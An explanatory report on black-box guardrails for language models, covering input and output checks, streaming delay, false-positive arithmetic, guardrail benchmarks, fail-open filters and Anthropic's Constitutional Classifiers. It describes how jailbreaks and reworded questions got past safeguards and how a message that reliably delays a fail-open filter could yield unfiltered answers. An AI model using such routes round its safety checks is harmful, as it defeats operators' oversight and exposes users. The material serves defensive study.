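# Enforcing Responsible-AI Policy from Outside the Model: Cost, Adaptability, Delay and Limits of Control

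## What it means to enforce a policy from outside a model

A responsible-AI policy is an organisation's set of rules for how an AI model should behave. For example, a bank may forbid its assistant to recommend particular shares, and the company that built the underlying model may forbid it to help anyone make a weapon. An organisation can make a model comply in two broad ways. It can train the model further, or it can leave the model unchanged and work on what surrounds it: the instructions the model receives, the text that goes in and comes out, and the actions the model initiates through other software. The second approach is called black-box enforcement because it treats the model as a closed box. The model subject to the policy is the governed model, and a component that checks, blocks or rewrites what passes into or out of it is a guardrail.

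Much of the appeal of enforcing a policy from outside a model is that it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Most businesses that use a leading model send text to the developer's servers through an API, a connection between two programs, and get text back. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most of the best models are available only in this way, which rules out any method that needs the internals. Developers, who do have the internals, use outside checks too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure does too much damage. A guardrail therefore usually sits around a model that training has already made fairly well behaved, which makes it harder to tell how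 much of a good result is due to the guardrail.

### Tokens, weights, activations and prompts

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

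The model computes with weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), puts the typical count at hundreds of billions or more. The weights contain no line reading "give no legal advice" that someone could find and edit. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights and can change the model's behaviour well beyond those examples.

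Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text to predict the next token. They differ with every text. Whoever runs the model can record them, but a customer using it through an API usually cannot.

A prompt is the text that the model receives. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (OpenAI calls a developer's version a developer prompt), and the user's words follow. Both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, which affects how far anyone can rely on the instructions.

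### One request, from end to end

A hypothetical online shop runs a support assistant on a rented model and has four rules for it: never handle card numbers, get a staff member's approval for refunds above £100, never disclose information about third parties, and never give legal advice. A customer writes that a lamp arrived smashed, supplies a card number, demands a £240 refund, and asks whether they can sue the courier.

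The shop's software first puts the system prompt, with all four rules in plain English, ahead of the customer's message. The prompt takes a few minutes to write, but it is a weak barrier because it is just more text for the model to process. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, says that every instruction has an authority level and that the model is instructed to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. A well-trained model will mostly do so, but nothing in the prompt can stop it if it doesn't.

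An input check examines the customer's message before the model runs. The check is often a classifier, a second model that scores the text for some kind of violation and flags it when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends running this quick check before the expensive part of the work. The lamp message is angry but breaks no rule about what customers may ask, so it goes through.

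Guardrails can rewrite text as well as block it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails software, gives masking sensitive data and rephrasing as examples. The shop's software replaces the card number with asterisks, so the governed model never receives it. Rewriting can go much further. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a second model to make each user's prompt clearer and fuller before it reached the governed model, which they left unchanged.

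The governed model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order, and then a request to pay out £240. Software that a model can call on in this way is a tool, and a model that works through tools is usually called an agent. The model cannot move money by itself. Only the shop's program can carry out the request, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare 240 with 100 and hold the payment until a member of staff approves it. A tool's output may also need checking. If the order record includes the phone number of a neighbour who took in the parcel, software can remove it before the model receives the record. When a check rejects a call, a guardrail library from OpenAI by default blocks that call and lets the agent carry on and explain the problem to the user, though a developer can choose to halt the run instead.

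The output check comes last. Suppose the draft reply says that the customer's refund awaits approval and that there is a strong legal case against the courier. A classifier for legal advice flags the draft. The software can then delete the sentence about the courier or replace the whole reply with a stock refusal.

Vendors divide this path in slightly different ways. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, for its Foundry platform, lists four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of rule, including one for documents the system retrieves to help answer a question and one for conversations over several turns. A rule works only at the checkpoints where someone has switched it on. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely overrides its underlying model's guardrail, so if the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in input and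 output, its tool calls are not scanned for violence.

Some of the shop's rules are easier to enforce than others. The £100 limit is exact, since a refund either exceeds it or doesn't. "Legal advice" is harder to define. For example, it's unclear whether the term covers telling a customer that a small claims court exists, and the output check can be no better than the definition it uses. Enforcing the rules this way also doesn't change the governed model. If the model tends to offer legal opinions to angry customers, it will keep drafting them, and the output check will have to catch each one.

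### White, gray and black boxes

Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, sort guardrail methods for models that assist researchers by how much access to the model each method needs. They borrow the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box from the survey by Dong and colleagues, which uses them to describe attackers. A white-box attacker can see all of a model's parameters, a gray-box attacker has partial access, typically to some training data, and a black-box attacker works from the outside. Pantha and colleagues apply these labels to defenders instead.

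Their white-box group contains fine-tuning, changes to the network's architecture, training to resist hostile inputs, and formal verification, which means proving that a model's behaviour meets a stated standard. The black-box group contains output filters, fixed rules for finished text, external fact-checking, content moderation, and detection of hostile inputs.

The gray-box group mixes methods that need different levels of access to the model. It includes chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. A customer can do both through an API with no special access. But the group also includes a form of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The gray-box label is therefore little help to an organisation deciding which methods it can use on a model that it only rents.

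Dividing enforcement methods into two groups works better. Black-box methods act only on the governed model's inputs, outputs and requested actions, while white-box methods read or change its internals. Retrieval, chain-of-thought prompting and the system prompt are therefore black-box, and fine-tuning the governed model is always white-box. This makes the black-box group somewhat wider than the one Pantha and colleagues had in mind.

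A classifier counts as black-box if it can be used without access to the governed model's internals, even if the classifier is itself a language model with trained weights. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe one such classifier, Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to sort the governed model's input and output into categories that the user specifies. Llama Guard is black-box because Meta didn't change the governed model's weights to make it, and a company can use it with a model whose internals it has never seen. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the governed model's activations as that model generates text, is not black-box. Although it alters nothing, only someone with access to the internals can attach one.

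Guardrail researchers make much the same distinction. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a proposal for a fast input classifier, separates "standalone" guardrails, which have no connection to the served model's weights, from probes attached to its activations. In *SoK*, a systematic review of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask whether each one would work on a model behind a remote API.

Black-box enforcement can involve a lot of training of a model other than the one being controlled. Whoever trains that other model pays for it, and a fair account of the cost of enforcement has to include that expense.

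### Five claims about black-box methods

Pantha and colleagues give their verdict on black-box methods in three sentences. It amounts to five claims, if one counts low cost and easy set-up together:

1. Black-box methods are adaptable.
2. They are cost-effective and easy to implement.
3. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the quality of the external rules and filters.
4. They can add latency, the extra time that a user or program waits because of a check.
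5. They give limited control over the model's deeper behaviour.

All five are plausible, but the paper measured none of them, and its conclusion leaves empirical validation to future work. It cites two other papers for support, but neither offers much.

The favourable claims rest on work by Cheng and colleagues, who rewrote users' prompts. They trained a rewriter with 7 billion parameters on about 14,000 pairs of original and improved prompts, then had a strong model compare the answers to the rewritten prompts with the answers to the originals. With GPT-4 as judge, and averaged over four sets of questions, answers to the rewritten prompts won more often than they lost, by 22 percentage points when GPT-3.5-turbo was answering and by about 10 when GPT-4 was. This is decent evidence that an outsider can improve a closed model's answers, but it concerns answers that people prefer rather than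 compliance with a policy. The results also don't include the cost of training the rewriter once and running it on every prompt.

The experiment also shows that "adaptable" is ambiguous. The same rewriter improved the answers of five commercial models, so it adapts well to a change of model. This doesn't show whether it would adapt to a change of policy, which is probably the more pressing question for most organisations. A rewriter that has learned one set of preferences from 14,000 examples might well need new examples to learn another, whereas a system prompt can be updated with a new sentence.

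*Building Guardrails*, the source cited for latency and limited control, is a position paper that reviews three open-source tools but doesn't time them. It does give a reason to expect delay, which is that NeMo Guardrails may call a language model three times in a single turn of conversation to work out what the user intends, choose the next step, and write the reply. The added delay depends on the size of the model and whether the calls can overlap, so it has to be measured. Wang and colleagues define this delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. They define extra graphics-processor memory in the same way, and criticize evaluations of guardrails for frequently leaving out computing use and wrongly flagged prompts.

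*Building Guardrails* is more helpful on the quality of rules, a subject on which Pantha and colleagues cite nobody. In it, Dong and colleagues argue that the hard part is often deciding what a guardrail should require. Their example is a crime-prevention assistant, which has to be able to talk about guns. They also object that the popular practice of setting a threshold on a toxicity score has no valid justification.

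"Deeper behaviour" is the vaguest of these phrases. It can reasonably be read as whatever the governed model would do without the guardrail, such as the shop assistant offering legal opinions. Read this way, it could be tested by removing the guardrail and seeing whether the forbidden behaviour returns. Evidence on this and the other four claims has to come from deployed systems, incidents and experiments and, for the limits of control, partly from mathematics.

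### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a violation that it lets through, and a false positive is permitted content that it flags. Three ratios describe how often it is right or wrong:

- Recall is the share of all violations that the guardrail flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all permitted content that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

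A guardrail's precision depends on how rare violations are, as well as on its recall and false-positive rate. Developers often quote only the last two, as if they fully described the guardrail. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 break the policy, and its guardrail has a recall of 95%. The table gives the result for two false-positive rates.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
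|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Permitted exchanges flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All flags | 10,940 | 1,949 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 49% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten out of every eleven flags are wrong, because 1% of the 999,000 permitted exchanges is far more than 95% of the 1,000 violations. For even half of its flags to be right, the guardrail needs a false-positive rate of roughly one in a thousand, about the same as the rate of violations. If violations were ten times rarer, only 9% of the flags from the better guardrail in the table would be right.

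This is a good reason to distrust precision figures from a test set. Developers commonly test on a collection with many violations, because otherwise they would have too few to count. A guardrail with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% on a collection that is half violations and half harmless text, but only 9% in the service above.

The effect of wrong flags depends on how the operator handles them. If the 1% guardrail blocks everything it flags, 9,990 permitted exchanges end in a refusal. If people review the flags at two minutes each, the 1% guardrail generates about 365 hours of work and the 0.1% guardrail about 65. A common way to reduce these problems is a cascade, in which a quick check looks at all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, better one. The operator can also move the threshold, though a stricter setting that catches more violations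 also flags more permitted content. Microsoft sensibly advises customers who find legitimate content blocked to try different severity levels until they find a suitable one, but this leaves customers to choose between missing more violations and flagging more permitted content.

A violation that a guardrail misses does not always lead to a harmful reply, because the governed model may refuse the request itself. Wang and colleagues measure two rates when they test guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The first is the share of attacks that the guardrail passes as safe. The second is the share that succeed against the whole system, meaning that the guardrail passes the attack and the governed model complies with it. The two rates can differ greatly. If a guardrail misses half of all attacks, few will succeed when the governed model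 refuses nearly all of them itself, but many more will succeed when the model usually complies.

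## Ready-made guardrail services: how much delay they add

Instead of building a guardrail, many organisations use the filter that comes with a rented model, send text to a separate moderation service, or install an open-source toolkit such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. These products are the best evidence for the claim that black-box enforcement is easy to set up. Microsoft, for example, switches on a filter for every customer who rents an OpenAI model through Azure, its cloud service. A toolkit takes more work, but one engineer can do much of it on a single computer. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, Geada (2026) tests a guardrail configuration this way against large, widely used collections of risky prompts. A companion guide, *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (2026), explains how to move the configuration to a company's servers.

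The delay these products add is harder to estimate because it depends on when the checks run as well as how long each one takes.

### Where the time goes

Suppose, for illustration, that each check, whether on the user's message or on a piece of the answer, takes 150 milliseconds (ms), and that the governed model produces its first token 400 ms after it receives the message and then writes 100 tokens a second. Most chat services stream their answers, showing each token as the model produces it, so without any checks the first word appears after 400 ms.

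When the checks run in series, the model doesn't start until the input check has finished, and the user sees nothing until the output check has passed the first block of text. If a block is 50 tokens and takes 500 ms to write, the first word appears after 150 + 400 + 500 + 150 = 1,200 ms. Waiting for the model to fill the block adds the most delay. Halving the block size would save 250 ms, compared with 150 ms from halving the duration of both checks.

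The input check can also run in parallel with the model. In the example, it finishes before the model produces its first token, so it adds no delay and the first word appears after 1,050 ms. More generally, the delay depends on four times: the input check (I), the wait for the first token (F), the time the model needs to write a block (W) and the output check (O). The first word appears after I + F + W + O if the input check runs before the model, and after I or F + W + O, whichever is longer, if they run in parallel. A 2-second input check would therefore still hold back the first word until the check finished.

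If the input check runs in parallel with the model and rejects the message, the operator still pays for whatever the model wrote in the meantime. The risk is greater with an agent, because the model may already have requested a payment or an e-mail. The software should therefore hold back any tool call until the check has finished.

Holding back the whole answer is the slowest arrangement. A 500-token answer takes 5 seconds to write, and the user sees nothing for 5.7 seconds.

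| Arrangement | First word appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Checks in series, 50-token blocks | 1.2 s | 5.7 s |
| Parallel input check, 50-token blocks | 1.05 s | 5.55 s |
| Checks in series, whole answer held back | 5.7 s | 5.7 s |

The checks delay the complete answer by at most 0.3 seconds. This hardly affects a program that sorts e-mails overnight, because it needs the complete answer before it can act. Someone waiting at a screen could otherwise read the answer as it is generated, so checking the whole answer first makes them wait more than 5 seconds longer to start reading.

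Smaller blocks require more checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a manual for software that sits between an application and a model, warns of these extra calls to the guardrail and uses 50 tokens as its example. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets a default of 50 characters for its agents in *StreamingConfigurations*, which is only about 12 tokens at roughly four characters per token. At this size, a 500-token answer needs about 40 checks. If each took 150 ms and they ran one at a time, checking would take 6 seconds for an answer the model writes in 5, and the text on the screen would fall steadily further behind the model.

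Checking an answer in blocks also affects accuracy. A filter that receives one block at a time can miss a violation spread over several. Sending all the text so far with each call avoids this, but checking a 500-token answer every 50 tokens then means processing 2,750 tokens instead of 500. Each check can also flag permitted text by mistake. If the false-positive rate is 1% per block and the mistakes are independent, a permitted answer of ten blocks has a 9.6% chance of being cut off. Real mistakes probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower that figure, but a false-positive rate measured on single passages may still understate how often streamed answers are wrongly cut off.

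### Showing text before its check ends

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for Azure customers, describes two filtering options for operators. By default, the service collects a block of text and releases it only if it passes the filter. With the asynchronous filter, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter alongside, so filtering adds no delay but text is shown before it has been checked.

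In exchange, users may see text that the policy forbids. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is around 250 tokens, or 2.5 seconds of writing at the speed in the example. In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words start to stream. The filter for copyrighted text then flags 991 characters that the service has already sent and stops the answer. The customer's application is supposed to remove those characters from the screen. Text flagged this late may also fall outside Microsoft's promise to protect customers against copyright claims.

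AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and adds that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. In the online shop described earlier, this mode would send the neighbour's phone number to the customer before any output check had found it, which is too late to mask it.

Whether a late check is good enough depends on the rule. Deleting a rude sentence a second or two after it appears undoes most of the harm, but deleting a password that late does not. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. This seems about right.

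Operators are nevertheless under some pressure to choose speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming library, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. Users report that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes this, but developers who switch give up checking the text before it is displayed. Microsoft has also made switching easier. According to an older version of its documentation, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, only customers it had approved could use the option, whereas now anyone can select it.

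### How long a check takes, and what it catches

Vendors tend to quote short delays. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, by the monitoring-software vendor Splunk, gives less than 5 ms for fixed rules or pattern matching, 15–50 ms for a trained classifier and 25–150 ms for a small language model acting as judge. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, deployed an open guard model that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and found that it added 1–1.5 seconds, roughly seven to ten times Splunk's upper figure for a judge. Model size, hardware and distance from the server could all contribute to the gap, so a buyer can learn little from a delay quoted without these details.

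*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider comparison of 22 set-ups: five open-source guardrails, five commercial services, and four general-purpose language models, each used as a judge with three prompts. The simple prompt listed ten kinds of violation, the detailed one defined them with examples, and the reasoning one made the model work through four steps before giving its verdict. The set-ups were tested on five collections of attacks, such as jailbreaks and instructions buried in very long texts, and five collections of permitted requests, including PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The paper defines a guardrail as a filter on a model's answers, but the judges' instructions concern users' queries, so the results probably describe input checks best.

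All the authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the commercial services tested and made one of the open-source guardrails.

Their measure of accuracy is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. They calculate it separately for harmful and permitted prompts, then average the two scores, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind. This average doesn't show the share of permitted requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks, but that share can be calculated for a set where every prompt is permitted. Everything the guardrail lets through in such a set is correctly let through, so P is 1. If R is the share let through, then F1 = 2R/(1 + R), which gives R = F1/(2 − F1). A score of 0.92 therefore means that the guardrail blocks about 15% of requests, not 8%.

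The table applies this conversion to PHTest, on the assumption that all its prompts are permitted. The attack score is the unweighted average F1 over the five attack collections, and the delay is the average over the same collections.

| Guardrail | Attack score | Harmless PHTest prompts blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's filter | 0.37 | 0% | 0.07 s |
| Enkrypt's service | 0.93 | 15% | 0.05 s |
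| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.87 | 12% | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.66 | 19% | 0.28 s |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 13% | 0.69 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.70 | 6% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 0.82 | 8% | 0.59 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 0.88 | 30% | 1.86 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning prompt | 0.92 | 25% | 8.59 s |

These models are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between them. If the earlier example uses the same guardrail to check both input and output, in series and with 50-token blocks, the first word appears after about 1.0 seconds with Azure's filter and 2.3 seconds with NeMo Guardrails. Claude with the reasoning prompt takes 18 seconds, which is too slow for live conversation. Models that reason over a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, add delay in much the same way.

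Azure flagged none of the harmless prompts, but this means little because it also missed nearly all the attacks in one collection, where its F1 score was 0.010. Bedrock blocked too many harmless prompts. Its F1 score of 0.112 on a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts implies that it blocked about 94% of them. This may be because many of those prompts tell the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do.

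Kuamr and colleagues conclude that any gain in safety must reduce usability, but their data support a weaker claim. Moving Gemini from the simple to the detailed prompt raised its score on all five attack collections, from 0.76 to 0.82 on average, while its average on the permitted collections stayed at 0.97. The delay rose on one group of collections and fell on the other. The reasoning prompt made Gemini block far more harmless requests. With Mistral Large, the reasoning prompt lowered the average attack score from 0.88 to 0.83 compared with the detailed prompt, and raised the delay from 1.6 to 8.7 seconds. An operator who moves the threshold of a fixed classifier has to trade safety against usability, but a badly designed guardrail can be both slower and less accurate.

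The commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the winner. Enkrypt's service has the highest average attack score, just ahead of NeMo Guardrails, and is among the fastest. But the authors built two of the attack collections for this test and had already published a third. On the two collections from other sources, it ranks twelfth and fifth out of 22. The authors also write that open-source classifiers and commercial services take well under 0.1 seconds, but only four of the ten in their tables do, and two of those four are Enkrypt's.

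The figures for NeMo Guardrails would change if another model replaced GPT-4o mini. NVIDIA supplies a tool that measures policy compliance, delay and token use for a customer's own configuration, and those measurements are a better guide than published figures.

A guardrail can cut its average delay by stopping its checks as soon as the result is clear. *PRIME Guardrails*, a proposed general guardrail framework, does this with a sequence of word rules, a comparison of meanings and trained classifiers. An operator writes the policy in a readable format, and a fixed program maps the policy and the risk score to an action such as allowing, rewriting or refusing. The proposal claims low delay but gives no measurements.

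The time saved depends on which requests skip the slower checks. Splunk recommends running fast checks first and slower ones only if the request passes. This blocks obvious attacks quickly, but permitted requests go through every check, which takes up to 240 ms by Splunk's own figures. A cascade that releases clearly harmless requests early adds less delay on average. If a 30 ms classifier clears 95% of traffic and sends the rest to a judge that takes 1 second, the average delay is only 80 ms, but one request in twenty is delayed by more than a second.

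### What a check costs

Buying a guardrail rarely requires a large initial payment. Microsoft, for example, sells its content-safety service pay-as-you-go, with no upfront cost. Azure still charges for prompts that its filter rejects, and when the filter stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the prompt and the tokens generated up to that point.

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a "decision model" that takes a text and a list of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing prose. According to Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), it costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and typically answers in 0.44 to 0.48 seconds. In a recorded example it answered four questions about a customer's complaint in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds. If the input and output checks each took 0.45 seconds, the first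 word in the running example would appear after 1.8 seconds with every step in series, or 1.35 seconds if the input check ran in parallel with the main model. Jev is slower than the best classifiers in the Enkrypt test, but it can take a new question in plain words.

Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, calculates the cost of checking 400,000 queries of 250 tokens each as $4.20 with Jev and $13 with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that also has to write its answers. That is about $10.50 and $32.50 per million checks, respectively. By comparison, the guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example produced 365 hours of human review per million exchanges. At these prices, wrong flags are a much bigger concern for an operator than the price per call.

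The arrival of decision models also prompted a benchmark from Red Hat, a software company. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. It presents the choice as one between the flexibility of a language-model judge and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails. Red Hat has a stake in the answer because it sells OpenShift AI, the platform on which Geada, a co-author of the benchmark, shows customers how to run NeMo Guardrails. The point about portability is still fair, because a company that runs its whole guardrail on its own servers doesn't have to send customers' messages to another vendor or depend on that vendor staying online.

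Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI had all followed TypeSafe with similar products by late October. Such checks also need tuning. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) found people using the default threshold of 0.50 without testing whether it suited their task, and warned that this can waste much of a model's accuracy.

### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail service can crash, or take so long that the application stops waiting. For these cases, the operator can set the software to fail closed, blocking everything it can't check, or to fail open, letting everything through.

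Azure's filter fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual HTTP success code, and the only sign that filtering failed is an error entry inside it with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry, and those who don't may never learn that an answer went unfiltered. With the check in place, a few lines of code can make the application fail closed by withholding any unfiltered answer.

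Other products leave the decision to the customer. API7's software for connecting applications to Bedrock's guardrails has a "fail_open" setting, which is set to false in the company's example. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks and allows failing open for matters such as tone or formatting.

Suppose a filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, in the earlier service with 1,000,000 exchanges and 1,000 violations. Failing open leaves about 1,000 exchanges unchecked, and on average one of them breaks the policy, compared with the 50 violations that a filter with 95% recall misses while it is working. Failing closed stops that one violation but refuses about 999 permitted exchanges. Failing open is clearly better for a rule about a shop assistant's manner of speaking. For a £240 refund, failing closed is better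 because a few minutes' wait harms the shop much less than a wrong payment.

The calculation assumes that failures are random. Azure's rule also applies when the filter is too slow, so anyone who found a kind of message that reliably delayed it could get unfiltered answers on purpose. Shortening the time limit to keep conversations quick makes timeouts more common, and if the system fails open, each timeout lets an answer through unchecked.

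## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: what protection costs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prohibits Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This policy leaves far less room for error than a filter for rude language, which can miss an occasional violation without much harm. Anthropic enforces it partly by training Claude to refuse and partly with classifiers around the model. It has published how much computing several designs of these classifiers use and how many requests they refuse. The figures show which design changes reduced computing or refusals, and which of those changes an organisation that only rents a model could copy.

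### From a written list to a trained classifier

The method starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content that Claude may and may not produce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which Claude may explain high-school chemistry and list common medications but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

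Training a classifier takes a large number of labelled examples, and real conversations about making nerve agents are fortunately scarce. Anthropic therefore generates the examples from the list:

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Each example starts from a category, so it already has a label.
2. Another model removes the examples in which the writing model refused by mistake.
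3. Software makes variants by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, which join the collection.
4. Anthropic adds harmless questions collected from contractors.
5. It fine-tunes a further Claude model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless text.

Sharma and colleagues call the permitted half of the list essential for limiting wrong refusals. If the training data contained no high-school chemistry, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything that mentions a reaction.

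The 2025 system has two classifiers made in this way. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier gives the answer a new score after every token, so that Claude can stream its reply and the software can stop it midway. This creates a difficulty in training, because the label describes a complete answer while the score has to come before the answer is complete. Anthropic trains the output classifier to minimise

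L = λ · N + Σ B(y, pₜ), summed over every token position t.

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens. B, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. N is the penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the classifier close to the language model it started from, and λ is the weight given to N. Because the sum covers every position, a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only in the answer's last sentence is also penalised at all the earlier tokens.

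Neither classifier uses Claude's activations, so a company with the skill and money could put a similar pair around a model it rents. Changing the policy requires editing the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

Anthropic also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, as the classifier without training it for the task. It gave the model instructions with no examples in one version, with step-by-step reasoning in another and with 32 examples in a third. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks and refused fewer ordinary conversations than any of these versions. They also used less computing, partly because Anthropic had built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

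### The first generation

An early prototype was very hard to break, but it refused too many requests to be usable. Through a bug bounty, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten of the test questions answered. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which should also have made it harder to break.

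Anthropic then expanded the permitted part of the list, reset the thresholds and moved to the smaller Haiku classifiers. It tested this version with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Three results from that test became the standard way to describe the system.

In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is a poor guide to ordinary use, since Anthropic had discarded any attack that failed even against a model without safety training. In a sample of prompts written by bug bounty participants, about 14% succeeded with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

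Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Anthropic reported in its announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. These results are for a narrow policy. When Anthropic applied the same improved method to a constitution covering all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

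Running the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude itself. This figure is their compute overhead, the extra computation a safeguard needs as a share of a baseline. Because the classifiers checked every exchange, they used nearly all of this extra computation on ordinary ones, such as those about recipes, homework and computer code.

A public trial in February 2025 was a better measure of the system's strength than the automated tests. For the first five days, no participant got answers to all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had worked for about 3,700 hours in total.

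### Checking the question and the answer together

Anthropic described a redesigned system in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that got past the older system, and attributes this largely to the system judging prompts and answers separately. Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens.

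The exchange classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic found that its existing input classifier already worked well on exchanges. However, the safeguard needed half again as much computing, because a Haiku-sized model now had to process every answer as well as every prompt, whereas the older output classifier had been a small model.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Anthropic next used a cascade, in which only the second classifier, which requires more computing, can lead to a refusal. A false positive by the first classifier therefore uses some extra computing and may add a little delay, but the user still gets an answer. This allows the first classifier to have a low threshold for flagging, so even a fairly weak model can catch nearly all the attacks.

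Let c₁ be the cost of running the cheap classifier on an average exchange, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the fraction of exchanges escalated. Every exchange incurs c₁ and a fraction f also incurs c₂, so the average cost is

C = c₁ + f · c₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, the cheap classifier screens every request and escalates about 10% of them to an expensive classifier, which costs about three times as much to run. If the expensive classifier costs c₂ per request, the cascade costs an average of 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂ per request, less than half the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of that cost.

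This limits the savings from more accurate screening. Halving the escalated fraction to 5% would cut the total cost by only about 12%, while halving the price of the cheap classifier would cut it by 38%. Even if the cascade escalated nothing, it would still cost a third of c₂, so making it much cheaper requires a much cheaper screening classifier.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. This saving was larger than the formula gives, mainly because Anthropic had also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated compute-heavy classifier alone.

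### Reading the model's activations

The much cheaper way of screening was an activation probe. Normally the software uses Claude's activations once and discards them. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations from all the layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

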